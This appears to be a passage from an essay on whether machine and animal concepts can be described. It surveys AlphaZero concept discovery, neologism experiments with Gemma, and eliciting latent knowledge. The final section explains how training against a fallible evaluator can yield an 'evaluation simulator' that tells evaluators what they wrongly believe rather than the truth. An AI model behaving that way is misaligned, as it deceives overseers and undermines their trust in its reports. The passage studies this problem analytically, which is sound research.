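*Golden Gate Bridge* is at least a concept that people already have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could also recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. So two very different players can develop the same concepts just by facing the same problems. This gives some reason to think that a dog and its owner, who live in the same house, may share concepts too.

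The overlap with human concepts may be smaller in the parts of a program most responsible for its strong play. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas like control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that make it strong.

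Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, and proceeded in three stages:

1. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines that it had considered, and searched for a direction *v* that separated them.
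2. They tested whether each concept was teachable. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

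In its simplest form, the search in the first stage is to

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ stands for the activations *t* moves into the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ for those at the same point in a worse one. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the numbers in *v*, favours directions that involve few of the network's units. (The search also has to exclude the trivial answer in which every number is zero.)

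Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same three or four concepts. Nobody gave the players a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
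|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players' scores rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. This is promising but not strong evidence, because there were only four players and four puzzles per concept. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and doubt that professionals who already search for unusual ideas would be so easy to prime.

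It is also hard to say what the players learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues say it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as using tactical threats to gain long-term advantages, but warn that any description in words will resemble ideas people already have, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

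### Learning a concept instead of describing it

When Stich argued that no content sentence fits Fido, he assumed that we can use only the concepts we already have. The grandmasters may have got around this by learning the system's concept and then naming it. Stich's own principle about shared beliefs allows this, because we can come to share more beliefs with a system by learning from it. Similarly, the students of his imaginary future scientist can presumably say what she believes once they understand her theory.

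This is a good answer for AlphaZero, at least if people can learn enough of what it knows. It works less well for Fido, because his concept of a bone differs from ours mainly in what it leaves out. We could coin a word, like Stich's "furrel", for whatever Fido treats as a bone. But we can't forget that bones come from inside animals, so we could only agree to ignore this when using the word, which is close to what Armstrong's defenders already recommend.

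We also don't know whether the grandmasters acquired *AlphaZero's* concept. They chose its moves more often, but could have done so for different reasons. Testing them on more puzzles, and more varied ones, would help, since players with different concepts should eventually choose different moves.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that we should routinely coin words for machine concepts, partly because familiar words mislead us. Researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept a new label, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. Stich had much the same worry about saying that Fido has the concept of a bone.

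Hewitt and colleagues accept that we may be able to describe any concept in the words we have, if we take long enough, but they argue that the descriptions would be too cumbersome to use, as if we had to define a house every time we mentioned one. Stich would not have conceded that much, since he denied that even a full list of Fido's triggers captured what Fido believes. A new word would avoid his objection only if people learned to think with it rather than treating it as an abbreviation for the list.

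Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a language model by giving the word a list of numbers, like the one the model has for every other word. They train those numbers on examples of answers that should or shouldn't follow the word, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In one experiment they wanted a word for answers that the model Gemma rates as good. They had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 to answers requested as "extremely not" good. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4. The more interesting result is that the new word worked with "not", even though none of the training examples had used it that way.

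In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a version of Gemma what its new words meant. It could often explain them, although nobody had trained it to. For example, it defined a word trained on incorrect answers as answers that lack coherence or completeness. The researchers checked such explanations by putting them into the prompt in place of the new word. Across seven simple concepts, the new words moved Gemma's answers an average of 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. Longer explanations, which a stronger model had summarised from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, moved them 83% of the way, and the best single synonyms moved them 39%.

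Gemma offered an odd synonym, "lack", for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from about 43 sentences to 16, and another Google model's answers also became much shorter. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a "machine-only synonym" for brevity, though it may not be so alien, since a person trying to make sense of "a lack answer" might well give a short one. Still, the example suggests that a model's English may differ from ours in places, so a sentence it offers as the content of its own state may need interpreting.

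Most of these experiments used concepts that people already have, such as brevity and flattery. One exception used a new word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability than to Gemma's usual ones. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the word, compared with 28% when the researchers showed it five examples instead. The researchers could state the test for these answers exactly, but an English speaker who read it would have little idea what such answers are like. The researchers were in much the same position as Stich's psychologists with their list.

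### Asking the system

Asking a language model what it believes seems much simpler, and Davidson thought that only speech could justify an opaque report of belief. But if people reward a system for answers they judge correct, it may learn to say what *they* would believe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains, they distinguished a "direct translator", which reports what the system itself represents, from a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

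Animals can do something similar. Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to solve sums by tapping its hoof, but it was reacting to slight movements its questioners made unintentionally when it reached the right number. It usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make the problem precise by representing the world as a set of causally linked variables and the system's beliefs as its own model of those variables. Suppose the system has observed *o*, and someone asks about a variable *Y*, such as whether a piece of code is correct.

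- The answer *y* is truthful if *Y* really has the value *y*.
- The answer *y* is honest if no other value is more probable on the system's own model, so that Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every alternative *y*′.
- An evaluation simulator gives whatever answer the evaluator would think most likely.

A football referee is honest but not truthful when they repeat a rare mistake by good linesmen because they trust them. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable settings, honesty and truthfulness are the same for a capable enough system whose observations settle the question. We might therefore hope to make a system honest by rewarding true answers.

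Their other theorems show why this can fail. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, then every system that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator, because saying what the evaluator wrongly believes earns more reward than saying what is true.

Even an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training can't guarantee that a system will be honest. For example, an engineer who checks a system's verdicts on code might always be right about the code used in training but miss a subtle bug elsewhere.

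| | Honest system that spots the bug | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Sound code in training | "Correct" | "Correct" |
| Faulty code in training | "Incorrect" | "Incorrect" |
| New code with a subtle bug | "Incorrect" | "Correct" |

The two systems earn the same reward in training. If nothing else in the training method favors one over the other, it may produce either.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method of this kind makes honesty *certain*, but not that dishonest systems are likely. They assume that feedback depends only on the system's behaviour, and that the method does not favour one system over another if both perform perfectly in training. The theorem would not apply to a method that favoured honest systems for some other reason, such as honest answering being simpler to learn.

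Friedl and colleagues also suggest using a system's internal states to provide feedback, which nobody could do with Clever Hans. This would help if researchers could identify what the system believes without relying on what it says. Probes don't yet fully solve this problem, because researchers usually train them on statements they already know to be true or false. A probe trained this way might also pick out what people would believe, and the difference would show only where people are wrong.

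*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, tells it how good each one is, and then asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This is meant to get the model to draw on knowledge it already has. But no evaluator in training is ideal, so the method depends on the model generalizing correctly to an ideal one.

All these proposals aim to get a system to give an answer it already has. To prove their theorems, Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. These assumptions exclude Stich's problem. As they point out, it isn't clear what it would mean to honestly answer a question about something that has no counterpart in one's own model of the world. If Fido could talk, and someone asked him whether the thing by the fence was a real bone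 or only looked, smelled and tasted like one, he might have no honest answer.
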